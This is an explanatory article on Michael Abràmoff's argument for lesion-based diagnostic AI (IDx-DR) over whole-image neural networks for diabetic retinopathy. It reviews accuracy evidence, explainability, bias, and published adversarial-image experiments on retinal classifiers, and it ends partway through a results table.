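# Michael Abràmoff's case for lesion-based diagnostic AI over black boxes

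## Diabetic retinopathy and two ways to build an AI that diagnoses it

Michael Abràmoff is an ophthalmologist and computer scientist at the University of Iowa. He designed IDx-DR, a program that diagnoses diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, from photographs of the retina. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine, meaning that it makes the clinical decision without a clinician reviewing the image or the result. Abràmoff holds that a diagnostic program should detect the lesions eye doctors look for and derive the diagnosis from them. The main alternative is a single neural network that turns a whole photograph into a diagnosis, a design he calls a "black box". He argues that lesion detection makes a system more robust, easier to explain and less prone to racial bias.

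Abràmoff was designing neural networks in the 1980s, according to a profile by the University of Iowa (2022). As a resident, he spent much of his time on yearly eye exams that only confirmed that diabetic patients were healthy, while other patients arrived after symptoms had begun, too late for the best treatment. He founded IDx, now Digital Diagnostics, to automate the exam. The company now sells IDx-DR as LumineticsCore. He therefore has a financial interest in the argument. IDx paid for the trial the FDA relied on, and Digital Diagnostics owns patents on the design that name him as an inventor.

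### The disease and its lesions

Diabetic retinopathy (DR) is damage to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that DR is the leading cause of blindness and vision loss among working-age Americans, and that more than 24,000 of them lose some vision to it each year. *Artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy screening* (Grzybowski, Brona and colleagues, 2019), a review that Abràmoff co-wrote, reports that about 93 million people worldwide had DR in 2012, including 28 million whose sight it threatened. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes get eye exams as often as recommended.

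Doctors recognise the disease by a small set of visible lesions. Microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the capillary walls, are the earliest visible sign. Hemorrhages are spots where blood has escaped into the retina, and exudates are yellowish deposits of fat and protein from leaking vessels. In advanced disease the retina grows new, abnormal vessels. *A systematic review on deep learning techniques for diabetic retinopathy classification* links the lesions to different processes (leakage, loss of blood supply, abnormal growth). Abràmoff calls these lesions biomarkers, meaning visible signs that clinicians already accept as evidence of the disease.

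Diabetic macular edema, a complication that swells the central retina, is harder to see in a flat photograph, which does not show thickness. Specialists measure thickness with stereoscopic photographs or with optical coherence tomography, a scan that produces cross-sections of the tissue. When they have only a flat photograph, they use exudates near the centre of the retina as a proxy for the swelling.

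IDx-DR refers a patient who has "more than mild" DR (mtmDR). This means that at least one eye has macular edema or reaches level 35 on the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study scale, a standard measure of severity. The cut-off follows US clinical guidelines, which recommend a yearly check for people with no disease or mild disease, and an evaluation for possible treatment for everyone with more severe disease.

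Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a test finds such patients. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears.

### Diagnosis without a doctor's check

A doctor who reads the photograph alongside the software can overrule a wrong output, but an autonomous system such as IDx-DR works without that check. If it flags a healthy patient by mistake, the patient sees an eye specialist, who finds nothing. If it misses disease, the patient is told to come back in 12 months, and nobody looks at the retina in the meantime. Abràmoff and colleagues therefore treat sensitivity as a matter of patient safety and specificity mainly as a matter of unnecessary referrals.

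They also list requirements for an autonomous system beyond accuracy. The software must determine within seconds whether a photograph is usable, because the person holding the camera may have no experience with eyes. It must return a result for the great majority of patients before they leave the office. Its accuracy must hold across ages, races and ethnic groups.

The FDA wrote similar requirements into the rules for this class of device, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018) reproduces. A manufacturer must document the algorithms in full, analyse the hazards, and plan for the failure of any component that could lead to a wrong report. It must also test the device under realistic conditions, measure how much results vary with the operator and the camera, and define in advance how large a software change can be before the FDA must review the device again. None of these rules requires lesion detectors,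 though the FDA remarked in its summary of IDx-DR that the software can analyse the disease features that matter to a retina specialist. Abràmoff later said, in Digital Diagnostics' *AI alone now making the diagnosis*, that the company's biggest challenge was the lack of any precedent for a diagnosis without a human present.

### The image-based design: Google's 2016 system

Google built the best-known image-based system, described in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, 2016). The team trained it on 128,175 retinal photographs from clinics in the United States and India. A panel of 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees graded each photograph three to seven times for the severity of retinopathy, for macular edema and for image quality. Each grade applied to the whole photograph, and the training data included no labels for lesions or their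 locations.

The network is a convolutional neural network (CNN), which learns its own image filters from labelled examples. Its early layers combine neighbouring pixels into local features, and later layers combine those into features of the whole image. Google used an existing architecture, Inception-v3, with 22 million adjustable parameters, and started from a version already trained to classify everyday objects. At each of many training steps, the network computes a grade from the pixels, and the training program compares it with the doctors' grade and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Google trained ten such networks on the same data and averaged their predictions.

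The system outputs a probability, from 0 to 1, of "referable" disease, meaning moderate or worse retinopathy, macular edema or both. A threshold turns the probability into a decision, and raising it lowers sensitivity but increases specificity. Gulshan and colleagues reported results for two thresholds on 8,788 gradable photographs from US screening sites. The lower threshold gave a sensitivity of 97.5% and a specificity of 93.4%, and the higher one gave 90.3% and 98.1%. The area under the curve (AUC) measures performance across all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect test and 0.5 for coin-flipping. Google's system scored 0.991.

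It was less clear how the network reached those grades. Gulshan and colleagues thought it likely that the network had learned to recognise hemorrhages and microaneurysms, since these predict the grade. But they acknowledged that it might also use features that doctors ignore or don't know about, and wrote that the exact features "are still unknown". Peter Karth, a retina specialist and consultant to the project, found this exciting. "We're not actually yet sure what the system is looking at", he told the American Academy of Ophthalmology. The Academy's article calls the system "unsupervised", which is misleading in the usual technical sense, because the network was trained on doctors' grades throughout, though without labels for the lesions.

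### The lesion-based design: IDx-DR step by step

An IDx-DR exam starts with four colour photographs, two of each eye. For each eye, one photograph is centred on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the other on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. The operator sends the photographs over the internet to the company's server. The analysis needs no other information about the patient.

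The first algorithm on the server checks only image quality. Its several independent detectors check that the right part of the retina is in view and that focus, colour balance and exposure are good enough. If the photographs fail, the operator tries again. In the 2018 trial, patients received eye drops to widen the pupil after three failed attempts, and the operator then made up to three more. Digital Diagnostics has since replaced this component. The FDA clearance reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* (2022) covers a new quality classifier and lists only one other change to the analysis software, an increase in speed.

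Usable photographs go on to the lesion detectors. Abràmoff and colleagues name detectors for microaneurysms, hemorrhages and exudates. Abràmoff also mentioned abnormal small vessels within the retina when he described the system to the engineering magazine IEEE Pulse. His group trained and validated each CNN detector independently to find one type of lesion within a region of a photograph. The training set contained more than 1 million small image patches from people with and without the disease.

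The group separately trained and validated another machine-learning algorithm that combines the detectors' outputs into one result for the patient. *Autonomous diagnosis of a disorder in a patient from image analysis* (Niemeijer, Amelon and colleagues, 2023), a company patent with Abràmoff as a co-inventor, describes how two such stages may be connected. The first model indicates whether a sign of disease is present at each of many locations in the image. The second model uses that output to produce the diagnosis.

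The patient's doctor sees one of three results: "mtmDR detected", with advice to refer the patient to an eye specialist; "mtmDR not detected", with advice to screen again in 12 months; or a notice that image quality was insufficient. The source code is not public, so outsiders know the design from publications, patents and regulatory filings.

Both approaches use neural networks. All of the lesion detectors are CNNs except the one for microaneurysms, which is a multiscale filter bank, a set of filters applied to the photograph at several sizes to find spots of the right shape. A CNN that detects hemorrhages learns its filters from examples, just as Google's network does.

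Google's labels described whole photographs, so any pattern of pixels that helped predict the grade could influence the diagnosis, whether it was a hemorrhage or a camera artifact. IDx-DR's labels described patches, and its fusion algorithm works from the outputs of the lesion detectors. A camera artifact can still cause an error in IDx-DR, but only by triggering a lesion detector or making one miss a lesion.

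Abràmoff has kept to this layout. His 2025 patent applications, listed in IPqwery's *Digital Diagnostics Inc*, include one for tooth decay and several for systems that cover many diseases. All of these use one model to extract biomarkers and another to turn them into a diagnosis. But the company's applications published in May 2026, with Evan Harvey as the inventor, describe systems that cut a photograph into tiles and feed them to a vision transformer, a newer kind of neural network, which outputs the diagnosis with no stated lesion-detection step. This is close to the design that Abràmoff, the company's founder, argues against, though a patent application does not show that a company uses the method in a product.

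### From mathematical descriptions to the 2016 hybrid

The lesion-based design is older than the dispute over black boxes. Abràmoff told the American Academy of Ophthalmology that he and others had wanted to imitate the brain with neural networks, but the computers of the time were not powerful enough, so they turned to automated image analysis. In the simplest version, a programmer writes a mathematical description of each type of lesion, the software searches the photograph for matches, and a rule combines them. By 2000 Abràmoff was publishing on the automatic detection of exudates and hemorrhages.

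This work grew into the Iowa Detection Program, the direct ancestor of IDx-DR. It had separate algorithms for image quality and for several lesions, including hemorrhages, exudates and new vessels. Its tools included mathematical morphology, which isolates shapes in an image, and wavelets, which break an image into patterns at different scales. Machine learning already combined the detectors' outputs. The group then tried to learn the lowest-level wavelets from data as well, but Abràmoff, Lou and colleagues reported in *Improved Automated Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy on a Publicly Available Dataset* that this brought "only marginal performance improvements".

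The step that did help, reported in that 2016 paper, was replacing mathematical descriptions with small CNNs as lesion detectors. The group left the rest of the older lesion-based system essentially unchanged, so the result was a hybrid. *Artificial intelligence for early detection of diabetes mellitus complications via retinal imaging* notes that AlexNet and VGGNet, two networks for recognising objects in ordinary photographs, inspired the CNNs.

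The test used Messidor-2, a public collection of 1,748 photographs from 874 people with diabetes at French hospitals. The older program had already run on the same photographs, and both versions were scored against the same reference, a consensus of three retina specialists. Abràmoff, Lou and colleagues (2016) found that the hybrid had a sensitivity of 96.8% (95% confidence interval 93.3% to 98.8%), the same as the older program. Specificity rose from 59.4% to 87.0%, and the confidence intervals are far apart (55.7% to 63.0% before, 84.2% to 89.4% after). The AUC rose from 0.937 to 0.980.

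The hybrid missed six people with referable disease, none of whom had severe retinopathy or macular edema. Together with the published percentages, that count implies that about 190 of the 874 people had referable disease and about 684 did not. The older program would have sent roughly 280 of those 684 to a specialist unnecessarily, and the hybrid about 90. Five of the paper's seven authors gave IDx as an affiliation, but the comparison is fairly clean because both programs were tested on the same photographs against the same reference panel.

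However, this comparison is between two lesion-based systems. It supports the view that CNNs detect lesions better than hand-written mathematics does, but it doesn't show whether a lesion-based system beats an image-based one. Google's system seems to make that second comparison possible, because Gulshan and colleagues tested it on Messidor-2 too. At the cautious setting, its sensitivity was 96.1% and its specificity was 93.9%, so it appears to match the hybrid's sensitivity with half the false alarms.

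The figures do not support that reading. Messidor-2 has no fixed answer key, as Grzybowski and colleagues point out, and each research group recruited its own experts to decide which patients were ill. Google's reference was the majority vote of seven ophthalmologists, and the hybrid's was the consensus of three retina specialists. Google's seven agreed unanimously on only 37.8% of the photographs that the majority called referable, so another panel could well have classified many borderline cases differently. The Google panel also came from the experts who had helped grade the training images, and Gulshan and colleagues themselves called for a test against independent graders. The three specialists in the hybrid study had no part in the training.

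The two groups also counted different things. Google scored single photographs, and 14.6% of them showed referable disease. Abràmoff's group scored patients, and about 22% of them had it, because disease in one eye was enough to count. The company also had to modify the hybrid system used in clinics to work without photographs centred on the optic disc, because Messidor-2 contains none. The seven-point difference in specificity could come from the algorithms, the graders or the way of counting, and we can't separate these effects using the published numbers.

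## Why Abràmoff prefers lesion detectors, and the objections

The published accuracy figures do not show which design is better, so Abràmoff bases much of his case on reasoning about how each should behave. His four main arguments are that lesion detectors back each other up, the design resembles human vision, people can see what a diagnosis is based on, and the risk of racial bias is lower. He put all four on one slide in *The Bidirectional Relationship between AI and Neuroscience*, a talk for the US National Academies, under the advice to "mimic cortical processing of clinicians as much as possible".

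### Redundancy

An eye that needs a referral often has several kinds of lesion at once. A system that misses the hemorrhages may still find the exudates and reach the right diagnosis. In the 2018 trial paper, Abràmoff and colleagues call the lesion detectors "partially dependent, and thus redundant". They suggest this may be why small changes to a photograph did less harm to lesion-based systems in his group's tests.

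The argument requires the lesions to occur together but the detectors to fail separately. If the same glare or blur hides every type of lesion, the extra detectors don't help. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an eye has all three types of lesion and some disturbance suppresses each of three detectors with probability 0.2.

| How the detectors fail | Detectors needed for a referral | Chance of missing the disease |
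|---|---|---|
| Independently | One | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% |
| Independently | Two | 3 × (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8) + 0.8% = 10.4% |
| All together | One or two | 20% |

If the detectors always fail together, three are no better than one. IDx-DR's detectors probably fall somewhere between that and failing independently. A disturbance that causes errors in the CNNs may not affect the microaneurysm filter bank. But all the detectors work from the same photographs, and the CNNs may share weaknesses because they were trained in similar ways.

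Redundancy can also increase false alarms. Suppose that each of three detectors independently raised a false alarm in 5% of healthy eyes. If one detector were enough for a referral, the system would flag 14.3% of healthy eyes. Requiring two would reduce that to 0.7%. IDx-DR's fusion algorithm learned a compromise between these two rules from data.

The detectors are not interchangeable either. The microaneurysm detector cannot replace the others because microaneurysms alone indicate only mild disease, which is below the level at which IDx-DR refers a patient. A hemorrhage detector cannot replace the exudate detector when the only problem is macular edema.

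Image-based systems can have redundancy too. Google averaged the outputs of ten networks, and each could in principle respond to several kinds of lesion. Abràmoff's argument therefore depends on his detectors failing together less often than the parts of an image-based system do, which only experiments can establish.

The University of Iowa profile makes a stronger claim, that the combined detectors "can determine when any of the detectors are incorrect". This could work if the fusion algorithm learned which combinations of lesions are unusual. Many hemorrhages with no exudates might then suggest that the exudate detector had failed. But some eyes do have hemorrhages without exudates, so a disagreement doesn't prove an error. The profile gives no mechanism or data, and none of IDx-DR's three possible results shows the doctor that the detectors disagree.

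### Resemblance to the visual cortex

Abràmoff and colleagues call their design "physiologically plausible", meaning that it resembles the way the brain processes images. In the trial paper, they compare the lesion detectors to subregions of the ventral visual cortex, which identifies objects in humans and other primates. These subregions respond to particular categories of object. They compare the separate algorithm that combines the detectors' outputs to the fusiform face area, which brain-imaging studies found is involved when radiologists make a diagnosis from a scan.

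The parallel between the brain and the software is loose, because neuroscientists know the fusiform face area best as a category-specific subregion for faces, and the brain does not separate detection from decision as neatly as the software does. The comparison also fits the rival design. The American Academy of Ophthalmology article compares the layers of artificial neural networks in general to the visual cortex, and describes CNNs, which Google used, as even closer to "thinking".

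Even a close resemblance to human experts would not be evidence of reliability, because experts make many mistakes. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the living eye through a lens had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%. A system can therefore copy what doctors do and still miss a lot of disease. These figures do not show that reading lesions from photographs is unreliable, since the doctors were not working from photographs. The reading centre that judged IDx-DR in the trial also graded photographs by their lesions.

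The resemblance does support the weaker claim that a system relying on the same signs as doctors may make mistakes doctors can anticipate, such as confusing a bright reflection with an exudate. Its failures would then be easier to plan for, though not necessarily rarer.

### Explainability

Abràmoff, Cunningham and colleagues published *Foundational Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Utilizing Ophthalmic Images* in 2021. Several of them work at the FDA, though the paper does not represent the agency's views. It distinguishes three kinds of insight into a medical AI. "Explainability" is the user's insight into the clinical logic behind one patient's result. "Transparency" is the user's insight into how useful the system is for patients in general, including its limitations and the make-up of its training data. "Validability" is the extent to which someone can check the system without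 a clinical study, for example by inspecting its code. The paper assigns no validability to a black box, limited validability to a "gray box" and "enumerated" validability to a system built from detectors. "Enumerated" seems to mean that an inspector can go through the parts one by one.

If a lesion-based system refers a healthy patient, its engineers can check each detector's output. They might find that the exudate detector responded to a bright spot that was only dust on the camera lens. They can then add similar patches to the training data and retest that detector on its own. With an image-based system, they would start from a single probability and have to work out which part of the photograph had raised it.

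This kind of checking matters more when no doctor reviews the results. *The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026) warns that an autonomous system can repeat its errors across large numbers of patients. Abràmoff, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a clinician sees at most 30,000 to 40,000 patients in a career, while one AI system could serve hundreds of millions.

However, lesion detectors only partly explain a diagnosis. Their output shows where the system detected an exudate, but if the CNN mistook dust for an exudate, the output does not show why. The fusion algorithm also uses machine learning, so a full list of detected lesions does not show how much each one counted toward the diagnosis.

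The patient's doctor doesn't get that list. *Foundational Considerations* accepts that an autonomous system may report a disease "without showing how the AI system arrived at the decision". By the paper's definitions, the lesion-based design mainly improves validability, which helps engineers and regulators, and does little to make results explainable to the user. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) use IDx-DR as an example of a system whose results a separate tool might explain by showing the user a similar case.

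*Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (2021), by Babic, Gerke and colleagues, criticizes such separate tools. It distinguishes "interpretable" from "explainable" AI. An interpretable model makes its predictions with a function that people can follow, such as a short list of weighted factors. Explainable AI, as they use the term, still relies on a black box for predictions but adds a second algorithm that learns to approximate the black box's outputs in a simpler form. The explanation is produced after the prediction and may not match the real reasons for it. Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding". They add that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation, and that a plausible explanation can make users overconfident.

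This criticism applies less to built-in lesion detectors, because a record of their outputs shows what the diagnosis was based on. But Babic and colleagues also point out that modern systems often have several components, each of which may be a black box, so an investigator must piece together a series of partial explanations. A lesion-based system made of CNNs is open to that objection.

They want regulators to put more weight on well-designed clinical trials and less on explanations, much as doctors prescribe approved drugs without knowing the details of the trials. Abràmoff does not offer lesion detectors as a substitute for trials. In *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI* (2020), Abràmoff, Tobey and Char derived rules for evaluating autonomous systems from a review of the bioethics literature. Design is one of six areas the rules cover, along with patient outcomes, validation, the reference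 standard, the use of data and legal liability. IDx helped fund the paper, which uses the company's FDA authorisation as its example.

### Racial bias

Abràmoff and colleagues' fourth argument is that detectors for "racially invariant" signs of DR minimise the risk of bias. They write in the trial paper that DR is more common in some racial, ethnic and age groups than in others, but that its signs are the same in all of them. A doctor who sees many hemorrhages and new vessels in a diabetic patient will diagnose DR whether or not the patient is Hispanic.

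Abràmoff and his colleagues worry that an image-based network could learn a shortcut, treating retinal pigmentation itself as a sign of disease. Pigmentation affects the retina's colour and differs between groups, so this could happen if one group had more disease in the training data. In IDx-DR, pigmentation could affect the diagnosis only through the lesion detectors.

In *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on an article about informed consent, Abràmoff, Mortensen and Tava (2021) contrast "priors such as biomarkers" with "prior-less blank slate black box algorithms". A prior here is knowledge that the designers build in before training. Abràmoff and his co-authors write that IDx-DR avoids the many risks of black boxes, including catastrophic failure and bias. They cite three works for this claim, on adversarial images and catastrophic failure, and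 two of these come from Abràmoff's own group. Abràmoff and one co-author held shares in Digital Diagnostics.

The term "blank slate" exaggerates the difference between Google's network and IDx-DR. Google's network learned from the grades of ophthalmologists, who had looked for the same lesions, so it acquired clinical knowledge through the labels. IDx-DR's CNNs also learned from examples. The designs differ in how clinical knowledge enters and how tightly it restricts the result.

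A more serious objection is that a lesion can mean the same thing in everyone and still be harder to detect in some people. A dark red hemorrhage may stand out less against a darker retina, especially if the training patches included few such retinas. In the trial, for example, IDx-DR's specificity was higher in people over 65 than in younger people (p = 0.030). Abràmoff and colleagues think this is probably because a membrane on the surface of the retina is often highly reflective in younger people and can look like exudates. The trial found no significant effect of race on accuracy, but a lesion-based design does not guarantee that result.

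Abràmoff has since made the claim more cautiously. In *Considerations for addressing bias in artificial intelligence for health equity* (2023), he, Tarver and colleagues write that racially invariant priors "may be one approach" to preventing bias. They divide a product's life into phases, from the first idea to monitoring after release, and argue that each phase can introduce bias even if the developers removed all of it from the earlier ones. Training data may leave out people with poor access to care. If clinicians supply the reference diagnoses, the system may learn their biases. An accurate test may still widen inequality if poorer clinics can't afford it. Lesion detectors address only some of these problems.

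### What lesion detectors leave out

A system that looks only for known lesions cannot use signs that nobody has discovered yet. Ursula Schmidt-Erfurth, an ophthalmologist at the Medical University of Vienna, sees this as a reason to give networks more freedom. She told the American Academy of Ophthalmology that her group's algorithms "are searching by themselves and identifying entirely new biomarkers", and that this would help doctors understand disease beyond conventional knowledge.

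Abràmoff partly agrees. In the same article he described "a huge role for neural networks in research", for example to find out whether high blood pressure is associated with some feature of the retina. At that stage, he said, it does not matter that nobody can fully explain the network, because researchers can investigate the association once they know it exists. This suggests that opaque networks could discover signs, researchers could confirm them, and developers could then build detectors for them. But if an opaque network already diagnosed more accurately than the existing detectors, patients would get worse diagnoses while the research went on.

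That drawback is central to the philosopher Alex John London's argument against favouring interpretable systems. Hatherley and colleagues quote his view that, without assurance of offsetting benefits, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice". London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. He argues that patients care more about whether a treatment works than whether their doctor can explain it.

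Hatherley and colleagues reply that accuracy does not guarantee better health. Doctors may reject a system they don't understand, even after seeing it perform well, and then its accuracy doesn't help patients. They conclude that a less accurate but more interpretable system may sometimes help patients more, and that always preferring accuracy could therefore be a lethal prejudice too. This reply is weaker for an autonomous system, because no clinician interprets the image or adjusts the result. It still partly applies, since a doctor must choose to use the system and a patient must decide whether to act on a referral.

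London's charge also assumes that interpretability reduces accuracy. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Hatherley and colleagues cite, calls this trade-off a myth. She argues that interpretable models are often as accurate as black boxes, and that researchers who assume otherwise never try to build them. Her case is strongest for structured data with meaningful categories, such as medical records, but she and a co-author also cite successes in image recognition. For DR, the charge would apply to Abràmoff's design only if image-based systems were more accurate, and the comparison on Messidor-2 could not establish that.

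### A network that shows its local evidence

Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, tested a design that lies between the two. Their network, a "sparse BagNet", learns only from grades for whole photographs, as Google's did, and has no separate lesion detectors. But its structure forces it to judge small areas one at a time:

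1. The network divides a photograph of 512 × 512 pixels into overlapping patches of 33 × 33 pixels.
2. It gives each patch a score for evidence of DR, without using the rest of the photograph.
3. It arranges the scores in a map and averages them.
4. It converts the average into a probability of disease.

During training, the program minimises the classification error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute scores in the map. The penalty pushes most scores towards zero, so only a few areas stand out. The network calculates its result from the map, so the map is part of the decision rather than a reconstruction made afterwards.

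The team trained the BagNet on 34,350 photographs to detect any DR, including mild disease, which is harder than IDx-DR's task. For comparison, they trained ResNet-50, a standard image-based network, in the same way. On 6,956 test photographs, the BagNet had an accuracy of 90.6% and ResNet-50 had 91.4%. The team calls the two comparable, but ResNet-50 had the higher AUC, 0.935 against 0.904, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. The BagNet's sensitivity was 70.9%, against 76.5% for ResNet-50. On ten outside datasets, ResNet-50 had the higher AUC in six and the BagNet in four. Interpretability therefore seems to have reduced performance slightly on the main test, with no consistent reduction on the outside datasets.

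The BagNet's maps pointed to lesions much more accurately than an after-the-fact explanation did. Three ophthalmologists marked the lesions on 65 of the test photographs, and 94% of the areas that the BagNet highlighted contained a marked lesion. The figure was 66% for ResNet-50 with Guided Backpropagation, a common method for tracing a network's output back to the pixels. The team did not measure how many lesions the BagNet missed.

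Six ophthalmologists, three of them authors of the study, then looked for DR in photographs under three conditions. Each condition used 60 photographs, 20 each of healthy eyes, mild disease and moderate disease. The team chose photographs so that the network was right on exactly 75% of them.

| Help from the network | Accuracy, all photographs | Accuracy, mild disease | Time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
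| None | 61.1% | 48.3% | 15.2 seconds |
| Prediction and confidence | 75.8% | 61.7% | 15.9 seconds |
| Prediction, confidence and highlighted areas | 78.6% | 73.3% | 11.7 seconds |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the prediction. The highlighted areas added little overall, and their extra benefit for mild disease was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). They made the doctors about a quarter faster, but that would not matter in an autonomous system, where no doctor reads the photograph.

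The study weakens the claim that a developer must choose between lesion detectors and a black box. A network can learn from whole-photograph grades and still show which areas it based its own grade on. But its map of those areas is less specific than a lesion detector's output, because it marks an area as suspicious without identifying a hemorrhage or an exudate. Djoumessi and colleagues also warn that the explanations may be poor in advanced disease, where lesions can cover large parts of the retina and a small patch shows too little. They did not compare the BagNet with a lesion-based system.

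## Experiments with adversarial images

If lesion detectors back each other up, small changes to a photograph should do less harm to a lesion-based system than to an image-based one. Abràmoff's group tested this with adversarial images, which are deliberately altered so slightly that a human sees no relevant change but a model misclassifies them.

### How small changes flip a diagnosis

Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its error. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the photograph to increase the error. The simplest way to do this is the fast gradient sign method. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, write it as follows, with x′ standing for the altered photograph:

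x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x; θ), y))

- x is the original photograph, as a list of pixel values.
- f is the network, θ is its parameters, and f(x; θ) is its output for the photograph.
- y is the correct label, such as "referable disease".
- L is the loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the correct label.
- ∇ₓ L is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss rises or falls as each pixel value increases.
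- sign keeps only the direction: +1 where a higher pixel value increases the loss, and −1 where a lower one does.
- ε is the size of the change to each pixel value.

The changes are tiny, but they all push the output the same way. As an invented example, suppose a network adds up a million pixel values, each weighted by +0.001 or −0.001. Changing every value by 0.01 in the harmful direction shifts the total by 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically shifts by only about 0.01. Real networks are more complicated, but Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, report that researchers generally trace adversarial images to the parts of a network that behave linearly like this.

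Bortsova and colleagues compared adversarial changes with random ones on retinal photographs. They changed each pixel by at most 0.02 (ε) on a scale from −1 to 1, or 1% of the range, which was almost invisible. The attack reduced the average AUC of their networks from 0.86 to 0.44, which is worse than chance. When the team shuffled the same changes randomly among the pixels, the AUC was 0.85.

Stronger attacks repeat the calculation in small steps. Projected gradient descent, for example, recalculates the gradient after each step and keeps the total change to any pixel value within ε.

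The formula requires the network's parameters. An attacker who has them can compute the changes on the target network itself, which is a direct attack. Otherwise, the attacker can compute the changes on a substitute network and hope that they also fool the target, which is a transferred attack. Researchers usually call these "white-box" and "black-box" attacks. "Black box" here means that the attacker lacks the parameters, whereas Abràmoff uses the term for a type of design.

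A system may survive a transferred attack just because it differs from the substitute. This matters for the Iowa experiments.

### The Iowa experiments

Abràmoff's group presented its first results at an ophthalmology conference in May 2017, under the title *Catastrophic Failure in Image-Based Convolutional Neural Network Algorithms for Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy* (Lynch, Shah and colleagues, 2017). Abràmoff told the American Academy of Ophthalmology that his team had changed a few pixels in photographs of eyes with DR, and that ophthalmologists could not see the changes. Image-based CNNs classified more than half of the altered photographs as disease-free.

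Abràmoff said the team had tried different image-based CNNs and "they all made the same mistake". This suggests the attack transferred well between them. But he did not describe any test of a lesion-based system, and said only that he believed such systems were "much less prone to these mistakes".

In 2018 the group published *Susceptibility to misdiagnosis of adversarial images* (Shah, Lynch and colleagues). They altered photographs showing referable DR, gave them to both kinds of system, and found that image-based CNNs were "significantly more susceptible" than lesion-based algorithms. Three of the nine authors worked for IDx, and a fourth was Abràmoff. The abstract omits the sample size, the error rates and how the team chose the changes.

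Some of these details appear in a review of attacks on eye-disease models, *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* (Zbrzezny and Grzybowski, 2023). According to the review, Shah and colleagues took photographs from EyePACS, a telemedicine screening programme, and used three systems:

- CNN-0, an image-based network modelled on AlexNet
- CNN-1, an image-based network modelled on ENet, a different architecture
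- the lesion-based hybrid that Abràmoff's group had described in 2016

The team made the adversarial images using CNN-0 and a repeated version of the gradient-sign method, then tested the image-based CNN-1 and the hybrid on them. Accuracy fell by 45% for CNN-1 and by 0.6% for the hybrid. The review does not specify the number of photographs or whether the declines are in percentage points. Its account also differs from the abstract, which describes changes to "a limited number of pixels". The gradient-sign method normally changes almost every pixel in an image.

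If the review is right, Shah and colleagues tested the hybrid, lesion-based system with images made to fool CNN-0, not the hybrid itself. CNN-1 had learned the same task as CNN-0, so it was likely to share some of its weaknesses, whereas the hybrid's CNNs had learned to find lesions and its microaneurysm detector was not a CNN. The hybrid's small drop in accuracy could mean that it is hard to fool, or that the images were made to fool a different kind of system.

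Architecture alone probably doesn't explain the gap. CNN-1 had a different architecture from CNN-0 and still did badly, while the hybrid's CNNs were partly inspired by AlexNet. The hybrid also had a different task, different training data and a separate fusion algorithm, so the experiment cannot show which of these protected it.

A fairer test would compute the changes on the hybrid itself. The redundancy argument requires the lesion detectors to fail independently, but such an attack could try to suppress them all at once. The fusion algorithm might lack a gradient the attacker can use, but that would not rule out an attack. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025), a survey, describes one method that works when a defence hides the gradient and others that need only the system's final decisions. Carlini and colleagues (2019), whose advice Bortsova and colleagues summarise,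 recommend adapting attacks to the system under test to estimate its worst-case performance.

The Iowa comparison also covered only missed disease, because Shah and colleagues altered only photographs of diseased eyes. An attacker may have to suppress several detectors to make a lesion-based system miss disease, but triggering one or two might be enough to make it refer a healthy patient, so the design could be easier to fool in that direction.

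### Independent attacks on image-based networks

Other groups have confirmed that image-based networks are fragile. Finlayson and colleagues, at Harvard and MIT, trained a ResNet-50 network to detect referable DR, then used projected gradient descent to alter the photographs so that the network would misclassify them. Its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the original photographs to 0% on the altered ones, and its average confidence in the wrong answers was 100%. When the alterations were computed on a separately trained network with the same architecture, its accuracy fell to 0.01%.

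They also made a visible patch that worked on any photograph. It reduced accuracy to 0.3% in a direct attack and 3.9% in a transferred one. A patch cut from an ordinary retinal photograph left accuracy at 78.5%, so covering part of the retina does not by itself explain the drop.

Yoo and Choi (2020) attacked classifiers for DR and macular edema. According to Zbrzezny and Grzybowski, Yoo and Choi used the single-step gradient-sign method on ordinary retinal photographs, ultra-widefield photographs and optical coherence tomography scans. Defences such as noise filters and adversarial training, which adds altered images to the training data, could reduce the effect of the attacks.

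None of these experiments included a lesion-based system. They support Abràmoff's criticism of image-based networks, but they don't show that his design is safer.

### Why some attacks transfer and others fail

Bortsova and colleagues studied how much the success of an attack transferred from one network to another depends on how similar the networks are. They used a public collection of 88,702 retinal photographs and two common architectures, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121. They trained target networks on about 39,000 photographs and made the adversarial images on substitute networks that differed from the targets in various ways. All the networks were image-based. The table gives the results for networks that started from random parameters.

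| Substitute network | Target's AUC |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 |
| Same architecture, same training photographs | 0.44 |
| Same architecture, different photographs | 0.56 |
| Different architecture, same photographs | 0.55 |
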